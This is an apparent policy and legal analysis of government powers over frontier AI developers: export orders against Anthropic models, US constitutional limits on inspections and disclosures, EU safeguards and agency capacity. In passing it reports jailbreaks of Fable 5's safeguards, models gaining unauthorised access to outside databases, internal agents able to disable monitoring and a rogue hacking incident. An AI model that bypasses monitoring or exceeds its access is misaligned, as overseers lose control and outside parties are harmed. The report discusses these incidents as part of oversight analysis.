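On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, when officials first raised their concerns and what Anthropic had to do to regain access. The signatories included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

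They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler partly answered this at a House hearing in July, where he said that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

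That answer is reasonable for the provision on military intelligence, the usual kind of basis for such letters. It is less convincing for the provision on emerging technologies, because the members had asked about the separate process attached to it. Relying on both provisions gave Lutnick two ways to defend the order in court, but it also exposed him to the objection that he had skipped a step.

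Kessler told the same hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary testing. His remark is better evidence of pressure than the timing of the order alone, because he is in charge of export controls.

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5, went to court before Anthropic did, suing on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argues, among other things, that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows. Such a case faces two obstacles. The 2018 law exempts decisions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Lutnick also lifted the order a week after the suit began, so the government could argue that there was nothing left for a judge to decide.

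### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. It also lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. President Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023.

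The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies using, or planning to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was clear and public, so a developer could work out in advance whether it had to report. The government did not need evidence that a model was dangerous to require a report.

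Wilfully withholding information under the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is weak compared with the penalties in later bills. A company could also have argued that a law about defence production did not cover commercial chatbots, although the government could fairly have replied that the armed forces use the same models.

The more serious weakness was that the duty depended on one president's order. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not completed it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a later president could not revoke its reporting duties without Congress.

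### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Five months before the export order, Anthropic was already in a contract dispute with the Defense Department. Officials wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out the control of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Herrera and Nolan say no American business had received before.

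A government, like any customer, can normally choose its suppliers. The designation went further because it also stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. A contractor that used Claude to write code for a Pentagon project, for example, had to find another tool.

Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, one of the supply-chain laws, to address the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, for instance by hiding a back door in a component. A company that openly refuses two uses of its product does not fit that description well. The law requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to congressional committees, but it does not guarantee the supplier a hearing beforehand. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting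 it in court in mid-June.

The dispute made the reasons for the export order harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order and linked it to his break with Anthropic, which encouraged suspicion that the administration was punishing the company. But the jailbreak report was real and came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Without published criteria for the order, outsiders cannot tell how much the jailbreak and the dispute each contributed to the decision.

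### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC does not need an AI statute for this because its founding law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promised safeguards it did not have could be guilty of deception, whatever its product.

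The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony. A company that objects can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and if the company still refuses, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it. This process takes longer than an "is informed" letter, but the company can contest the demand before it faces any penalty for refusing.

To change what a developer does, the FTC must bring a case and prove it, or reach a settlement. Settlements can be far-reaching. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures, after the FTC accused it of misleading them. But a test based on deception is not well suited to catastrophic risk, because a developer can describe a dangerous model honestly.

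| Power | What officials have to show | Notice to the company | Evidence the company receives | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence | None required | None required | Lawsuit, mostly outside the usual law on challenging agencies |
| Defense Production Act reporting | That the information serves national defence | Published order or rule | None, because reporting implies no wrongdoing | Lawsuit |
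| Supply-chain designation under section 3252 | Risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system | None required | Officials can withhold it | Lawsuit |
| FTC investigation | That the demand is relevant to possible unfair or deceptive practices | Written demand | The agency's case, if it brings one | Request to narrow the demand, then court |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order (bill) | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Before the order, unless the risk is too urgent | Everything the order relies on, at the hearing | Hearing, then court |

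### What the exclusivity clause would leave open

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would have stopped Lutnick from using export controls if he had said in June that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack. He would have had to use the emergency procedure in section 8 instead.

But Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. On a plain reading, the clause would allow him to send the same letter again. Anthropic could reply that the real reason was the jailbreak, as officials had told reporters, and that the government should not be able to avoid the clause by describing the danger differently. A judge would then have to decide whether to accept the official reason or question it.

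The clause might also give developers the least protection when the danger is smallest. An official who believed a model could kill thousands would have to meet the bill's standard of proof, but one who worried about a lesser harm would fall outside the clause and could look for another law with a lower standard.

National-security officials would have another reason to prefer export controls, because their evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages and they would be reluctant to share it with a developer at a hearing. If they had good intelligence that a foreign agency was about to steal a model's weights, a quick and confidential order would be easy to defend, and Congress would probably not want to prohibit it.

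Several other forms of pressure would remain. The Defense Department could still refuse to buy from a company, and the FTC could still take action against one for deceiving its customers. Officials could also ask a developer to delay a release or limit it to chosen partners, as OpenAI said officials did with GPT-5.6 in June. The clause would not cover such a request because it is not a legal restriction.

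Congress could close most of the gap by defining the clause by an order's effect as well as the reason for it. For example, it could require the section 8 procedure for any order that in practice removes a model from the American market, while leaving officials free to control the transfer of weights abroad. Under that rule, Lutnick could still have stopped Anthropic from sending Mythos 5's weights to another country, but to cut off Fable 5's users in the United States he would have had to show the company his evidence.

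## Legal limits on access and orders

US courts can strike down a law passed by Congress that lets officials enter a developer's offices or shut down its model if the law violates the Constitution. In the EU, a developer can ask judges to annul a measure that breaches the treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most of these limits concern how officials use a power, so legislators can often satisfy them with careful drafting.

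### Inspections and warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and courts normally treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. On the same day, the Court applied the rule to a commercial warehouse.

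The Court also made this kind of warrant fairly easy to get. Police looking for evidence of a crime must show that they are likely to find it, but an inspector only has to show that the visit follows reasonable standards, such as the time since the last inspection. If Congress required a yearly security check of every company that had trained a frontier model, an inspector could get a warrant without suspecting the company of a violation.

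Officials cannot use an administrative warrant, which requires less evidence than a criminal one, for every purpose. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace without the evidence required for a criminal search, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. Officials would probably also need a criminal warrant to look for proof that a developer's managers had wilfully defied an emergency order, which is a crime under the FRONTIER Act.

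A few "closely regulated" industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law aimed at car theft. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the owner of such a business can expect little privacy. It set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
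2. The regulations would not work properly if inspectors needed a warrant.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) shows that the exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. A Los Angeles law required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the law 5–4. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

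For everyone else, the Court required "precompliance review", meaning a business must be able to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty for refusing. The review is required only if the business objects.

### Could inspectors enter an AI company without a warrant?

If Congress let Commerce Department inspectors enter any frontier developer's offices and data centres at any time, and fined companies $1 million a day for refusing, the government would first have to persuade a court that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry.

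The most useful recent guidance comes from *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told a lower court to reconsider whether a Kansas dog kennel's business was closely regulated. A summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors the judges identified. Some of them support treating AI as a closely regulated industry, and others weigh against it.

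| Factor | Application to frontier developers |
|---|---|
| History of warrantless inspections | None in the United States, which favours the developer |
| Extent of regulation | Mostly reports and publications so far; a federal licensing system would help the government |
| Similar laws elsewhere | California, New York and Illinois regulate these companies, but their AI laws do not authorise warrantless entry |
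| Threat to the public | The government's best argument, since legislators are trying to prevent incidents that could kill more than 50 people |

The appeals court added that a new industry could qualify without any history of its own if it posed a substantial new threat, and gave nuclear power as an example. A government lawyer would compare frontier AI to nuclear power. The developer would reply that almost all users of frontier models use them for ordinary work and that experts disagree about the danger. The Tenth Circuit's decisions also don't bind courts in California, where most of the large American developers are based.

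Under today's light regulation, a court would probably decide that AI is not closely regulated. The answer would be much less certain if Congress had also created a full licensing system. The Institute for Justice, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless inspections, complains in *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* that lower courts have extended the exception well beyond the four industries the Supreme Court has recognized.

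Even if AI qualified, the hypothetical law would have to meet the three *Burger* conditions. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest. The government could argue that requiring a warrant would defeat the law's purpose because a company might delete its logs within minutes of learning about an inspection.

In *Patel*, Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotel owners falsifying their registers, and the Court rejected it. Officers can still arrive unannounced, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the business. The Court also said that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until a hearing. That would be harder at an AI company, because an officer can't guard records on servers in several states. A court might therefore be more sympathetic to the Commerce Department than the Court was to Los Angeles, but a surprise warrant would still solve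 much of the problem.

The law would most clearly fail the third condition, because inspectors who may enter "at any time" could visit one company every week and ignore its competitors. Congress could improve the law by limiting inspectors to two visits a year, during business hours, to check who can copy the model weights.

If AI did not qualify as closely regulated, inspectors would need a warrant, the company's consent or precompliance review, except in an emergency, such as a company's AI agents attacking a hospital's computers. Congress would lose little by requiring a warrant for routine visits, since an inspector can get one without evidence of wrongdoing. The requirement would also avoid years of litigation over whether the company had to let inspectors in without one.

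### Subpoenas and remote monitoring

Administrative subpoenas face fewer obstacles because the company can object before handing anything over. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had demanded reports to check that salt producers were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate merely to satisfy itself that a company is complying with the law. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand reasonably specific, and the information relevant.

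Under that test, a developer would probably have to hand over all its results from testing whether one model deceives its monitors. It would have a stronger objection to a demand for every message its employees had sent in five years. Agencies usually win these disputes, so a company's lawyers often gain more by negotiating to narrow a request than by refusing it.

A government might also want to monitor data centres electronically instead of visiting them. In *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, upheld a Maine rule requiring some lobster boats to carry continuous location trackers, according to the legal database Casemine. The ruling would help a government justify continuous monitoring of a developer's computing use, but only if AI also counted as a closely regulated industry.

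Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to give the government access to customers' data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the customers have encrypted it. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting only records of how much computing each customer used, not their files or conversations.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property in this sense. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and a federal law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use some of it to assess competitors' products.

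The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. For several years the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in that period could amount to a taking. Later, the law gave companies notice that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted after that, because it had accepted the condition in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

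If the NSA received a model's weights under the Secure AI Act and kept them secret, the developer would probably still have its trade secret and would struggle to show a taking. If the agency gave them to a competitor after promising not to, the developer would have a strong claim. But it would normally get compensation rather than a court order to stop the disclosure, and compensation would not restore the secrecy of published weights.

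Congress could try to avoid such claims by warning developers that officials might share their material, but *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes this approach less reliable. In that case, the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of a farmer's crop, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its chatbot is like the raisins, while the government would argue that a model that can help make weapons is closer to the pesticides.

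A company must also identify its trade secrets precisely. When xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, a federal judge accepted that datasets might be trade secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had described its secrets too generally for him to rule in its favour. A developer defending its weights would find this easier, because it can point to a particular file.

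### Required disclosures as speech

A law that makes a company publish a statement can also violate the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's right to stay silent. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for such laws:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages to do.
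- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the easiest to pass. It covers facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

The last test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would pay no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court considered a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California required some pregnancy centres to display. It refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to the notice, saying that abortion was anything but an uncontroversial topic.

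Companies have since argued that other subjects are controversial too and have sometimes won. In the AB 2013 case, the judge treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech but applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. In March 2026, he declined to block the law but warned that xAI might still win later.

The appeals court for California and nearby states, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

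A climate case that the same court decided on 9 November may matter more for AI safety laws. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found two other requirements likely unconstitutional: reporting emissions by suppliers and customers, and publishing a report on the company's financial risks from climate change. It considered the financial risk report a subjective, forward-looking judgment on a politically contested issue.

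Under this reasoning, some duties in California's SB 53 would be easier to defend than others. A report that someone copied a model's weights on 3 May describes a fact about the company's own operations. A published assessment of whether a model might cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk report. California could answer that SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and conclusions, and that customers need the information to compare products. But the state defines catastrophic risk, and people disagree about how likely it is.

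Sending the assessment to officials in confidence might not avoid the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement for online companies to assess risks to children, even though the companies had to share the assessments only if the attorney general asked for them. A demand for existing test records is easier to defend because the company does not have to write an opinion. Testing by officials raises the fewest problems of this kind because it requires even less from the developer.

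### Hearings before and after an emergency order

The Constitution also bars the federal government from depriving a company of its property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of additional safeguards and the burden on the government. A company can usually expect a hearing before officials act against it.

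In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry that its inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. An order to stop a model that someone was using to release a pathogen would be easy to defend on the same grounds.

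The later hearing must still come reasonably soon. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a law that could make a suspended bank official wait 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act's hearing procedure takes at most 40 days, so courts would probably uphold its timetable. Letting the Secretary of Commerce review the Secretary's own order is less likely to be unconstitutional because the Court has long allowed one agency to investigate and decide the same case unless there is evidence of actual bias.

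The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable. The company can ask for reconsideration, but the Department of Homeland Security can deny the request by not responding. The government would say that the company can still go to an appeals court. The company would reply that a court has little to review when the order is unexplained. That is a good argument if the model has been offline for months. Congress could remove most of the doubt by requiring written reasons and a prompt hearing.

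A developer might also claim that an order restricts speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, accept that the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree. The government would probably rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the app's sale. The Court did so because the law addressed Chinese access to Americans' data rather than what people said in their videos. An order to limit a model's ability to hack power stations has a similar justification, but one prompted by a chatbot's political answers would be much harder to defend.

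### Safeguards in EU law

EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, which means it must be suitable for its purpose, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. If the Commission wanted to know whether a provider had tested one model for hacking skills, a demand for the test logs would be proportionate, but a demand for all the company's research records probably would not, because the logs alone would answer the question.

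European judges are more willing than American ones to allow inspections without a warrant. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need prior court approval, because judges could fully review the inspection afterwards. The Court still annulled two follow-up inspection decisions, because the Commission had briefed its officials before the first inspection about a separate complaint outside that inspection's scope. The AI Act does not give the Commission power to enter a model provider's premises, but the case suggests that legislators could add that power.

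Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information that authorities obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission applied the same duties to outside experts in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The Commission must also consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

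A provider can object to an expert, for instance because the expert recently worked for a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. A reasonable suspicion of bias might not meet this demanding standard.

Providers get further safeguards before the Commission fines them. They have at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. They can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed.

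Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named in advance by the provider get the full file, and they cannot show the documents to the provider's own staff. If the Commission's case relied on a competitor's safety tests, the provider's outside expert could read them but could not ask the provider's engineers whether the comparison was fair. Within a week of getting access, the outside team can request a version that the provider may see, but the Commission will agree only if the provider cannot defend itself properly without it.

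Companies must identify and justify their own claims to secrecy. If the Commission disagrees, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information. In that time, the company could ask a court to intervene. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a simple request for documents, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

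### Keeping weights and source code safe

When an authority obtains a copy of a model's weights, it creates another place they could be stolen from. This risk exists even at the NSA, which would receive weights under the Secure AI Act. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the agency. Criminals and foreign governments reused them, and one became part of the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

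Officials can avoid creating another copy by testing the model on the developer's premises. Under the bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, compliance auditors may likewise have to read documents on site and leave without notes. But a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may contain classified information, which the government would not want on a company's servers.

One solution is a locked room at the developer's data centre, with computers that the developer supplies and the government controls. The weights would never leave the building, and the developer would not see the government's test questions. This would cost more than an ordinary test, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment. For many tests, officials could use an API instead, since they need the weights only to retrain the model or examine its internal workings.

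Officials also have to protect the documents they receive. The FRONTIER Act would limit incident reports to staff with a specific need to see them. It would exempt the reports of independent verification organisations from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, but not incident reports or the unredacted versions of published documents. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the public-records law's general exception for confidential business information.

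An exemption from public-records laws stops competitors from obtaining a document through a records request, but does not protect it from hackers or dishonest employees. Federal staff who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can be imprisoned for up to a year, though this might deter careless officials more than foreign spies. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to learn whether officials ignored a warning. Publishing annual totals of incidents helps a little, but an independent inspector who could read the full reports would help more.

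### Federal preemption of state powers

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. A president generally cannot do this by executive order without authority from Congress.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. A state could argue that duties already in force when Congress passed the bill were not "new." But the bill would also bar states from enforcing such obligations, which suggests that it is meant to cover existing laws.

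States would keep laws that apply to businesses generally. An attorney general could still use a consumer-fraud statute to subpoena a developer that had lied about its safeguards. States could also opt in to the federal reporting system, giving up some of their own powers in exchange for a share in the federal ones.

Section 9 does not mention shutdown requirements, so a state could argue that it was free to make developers build a kill switch, or even to let its own officials order a shutdown. A developer would answer that a state order interfered with the federal emergency procedure, and courts sometimes find preemption on that basis even when a statute does not mention the subject. On its plain wording, though, the bill would remove states' modest reporting and auditing powers while still allowing them to adopt the more drastic shutdown powers that they have not adopted so far.

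## Whether agencies can use the powers they have

The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's files and model weights, but its AI safety unit has little more than 40 staff. The UK's AI Security Institute started with over twice the AI Office's budget but has no legal powers over developers. This mismatch between powers and resources may be one reason authorities have so far made little use of laws written for AI.

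### Staff, money and computing power

Before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office has been expanding since, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the news site Forkast reports a headcount of roughly 165 and a drive to recruit 40 more.

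Many of these people do not supervise models, because the office also helps to draw up codes of practice and advises member states. The office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it cannot pass a case to a national regulator if it is short of staff.

In May, Christoph cited a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has about that many staff in total today, but not all of them work on models. If those who do are mainly in the safety unit, that unit would have to grow about fourfold. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. He also warned that the Digital Omnibus, then still a proposal, would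 give the office more AI systems to supervise.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that UK AISI had started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. It also reported that the British government had freed UK AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy, and that at least two people had left the AI Office for UK AISI that year. Current budget figures for CAISI, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office are harder to find.

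The agencies all recruit from the same small group of specialists. Hatheway writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

She also estimates that the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. But the Commission can ask to run its tests on the provider's infrastructure, so it would need substantial computing power of its own mainly if it wanted to retrain a model without the provider's help.

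### What California receives and can check

When SB 53 took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had no official reporting system, and companies had to use the contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

The state has not yet published its first annual incident totals. On the default schedule, each large developer should have sent the office at least three summaries of its internal-use risks by December.

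Officials have few ways to check this material. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures, so there is no common basis for comparing two companies' safety frameworks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that even a detailed report may be hard to verify, and suggests that outside evaluators could help confirm companies' claims.

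*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behaviour, examined what several laws and standards require and what evidence they accept. It rated California's SB 53 red for the feasibility of verification, because independent verifiers do not yet have the access they need at scale. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, did better because outsiders can review and reproduce its results. Even when a company complies fully with SB 53, officials may be unable to confirm its claims.

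Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to SB 53 in their Carnegie study, published on 10 November. They write that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they act late. The law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. In the year after it passed, some risks that had been hypothetical were documented, including models finding unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

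The study leaves California to settle questions such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents. Triage matters because a small office that receives 30 reports in a week has to know which one to read first. The study also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom had already ordered state agencies to recommend ways to strengthen the law, including by making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In recommendations released two months later, the agencies called for the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor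 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state might also assign auditors to companies, and a surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

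Baseline standards would make the existing reports more useful by giving officials something to compare them with. Using the shutdown power would be far harder for the state's staff, who might have to decide within hours whether to believe a developer's engineers or an outside tester. A wrong decision could cut off millions of users.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The most prominent enforcement case so far relies on much older laws than SB 53. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had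 used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). SB 53 allows far larger penalties, but the Hugging Face breach barely fits the law's list of reportable incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

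The case also suggests that the state's knowledge is limited. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Bonta's suit concerns a breach that OpenAI had made public. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also draws on the company's later disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring. Nearly 11 months after SB 53 took effect, the complaint states that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency.

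Forkast reports that the EU's AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers on 29 August, on subjects including safety and copyright, and that it issued no fines in the first month. These details deserve some caution because they come from one news site rather than from the Commission.

| Authority | Power over frontier developers | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
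| EU AI Office and Commission | Compulsory requests, testing, restrictions and fines | Reported requests to more than 30 providers; no publicly known evaluation, restriction or fine |
| California attorney general | Penalties under SB 53; older consumer and nuisance laws | No publicly known SB 53 penalty; one suit over the Hugging Face breach under older laws |
| New York's new office | Reports and rules under the RAISE Act | None; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
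| US Commerce Department | Export controls | One order against two Anthropic models, lifted after 18 days |
| CAISI | None of its own | More than 40 voluntary evaluations by May |
| UK AISI | None | Voluntary tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

### Early days or lack of capacity?

Some of this record is sparse because the laws are new. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for a month. By December, the Commission had held its enforcement powers over AI models for only four months.

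The Digital Services Act shows how long enforcement can take. Its main duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, although the enforcement team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. The first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025. On that timetable, it is too early to expect an AI fine, regardless of how many people the AI Office employs.

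The lack of a publicly known Article 92 evaluation is harder to explain by time alone. UK AISI got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, so a government does not need a year to learn something from a model. But the Commission can test for compliance only after finding a developer's documents insufficient, and it would have been reading the first answers only in the autumn. It could also be testing a model without announcing it.

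Capacity will probably matter more once those answers lead to follow-up work. Suppose an evaluation takes five specialists two months. If half of a 40-person unit did nothing else, the unit could finish 24 evaluations a year, fewer than one for each provider that reportedly received a request. The office could concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models, but each may release several models a year, in which case the office would have to choose which to leave untested.

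California's difficulty comes from its law, SB 53, rather than from a lack of staff. Attorney General Bonta's office evidently has the lawyers to sue a large developer, and he says the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 known incidents. But SB 53 defines an incident narrowly and requires only brief reports, so he had little information to act on. More staff at the Office of Emergency Services would not have changed the definition or the reports.

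An agency that lacks expertise may also use its power too readily. The bureau behind the June order against Anthropic's models regarded analysing them as CAISI's job. With a larger technical staff of its own, it might have acted differently, or at least explained itself better.

### How banks and nuclear plants compare

Regulators in some other industries keep staff inside the companies they supervise. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. If the AI Office's safety unit divided its staff equally among 30 providers, each would get between one and two people, none of them based at the company.

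The gap looks smaller after adjusting for company size. JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees in 2012, or about 4,000 for each examiner. At that ratio, an AI developer with 4,000 staff would need one examiner. But headcount is a poor guide to how much harm a company could do, and examining a single frontier model may require several kinds of specialist.

Bank examiners can also compare a bank's capital with its risky assets, using rules that regulators have refined over decades. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent for measuring the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Nuclear inspectors examine reactors that stay in place, whereas a developer can move an AI model to another data centre overnight or replace it with a new version.

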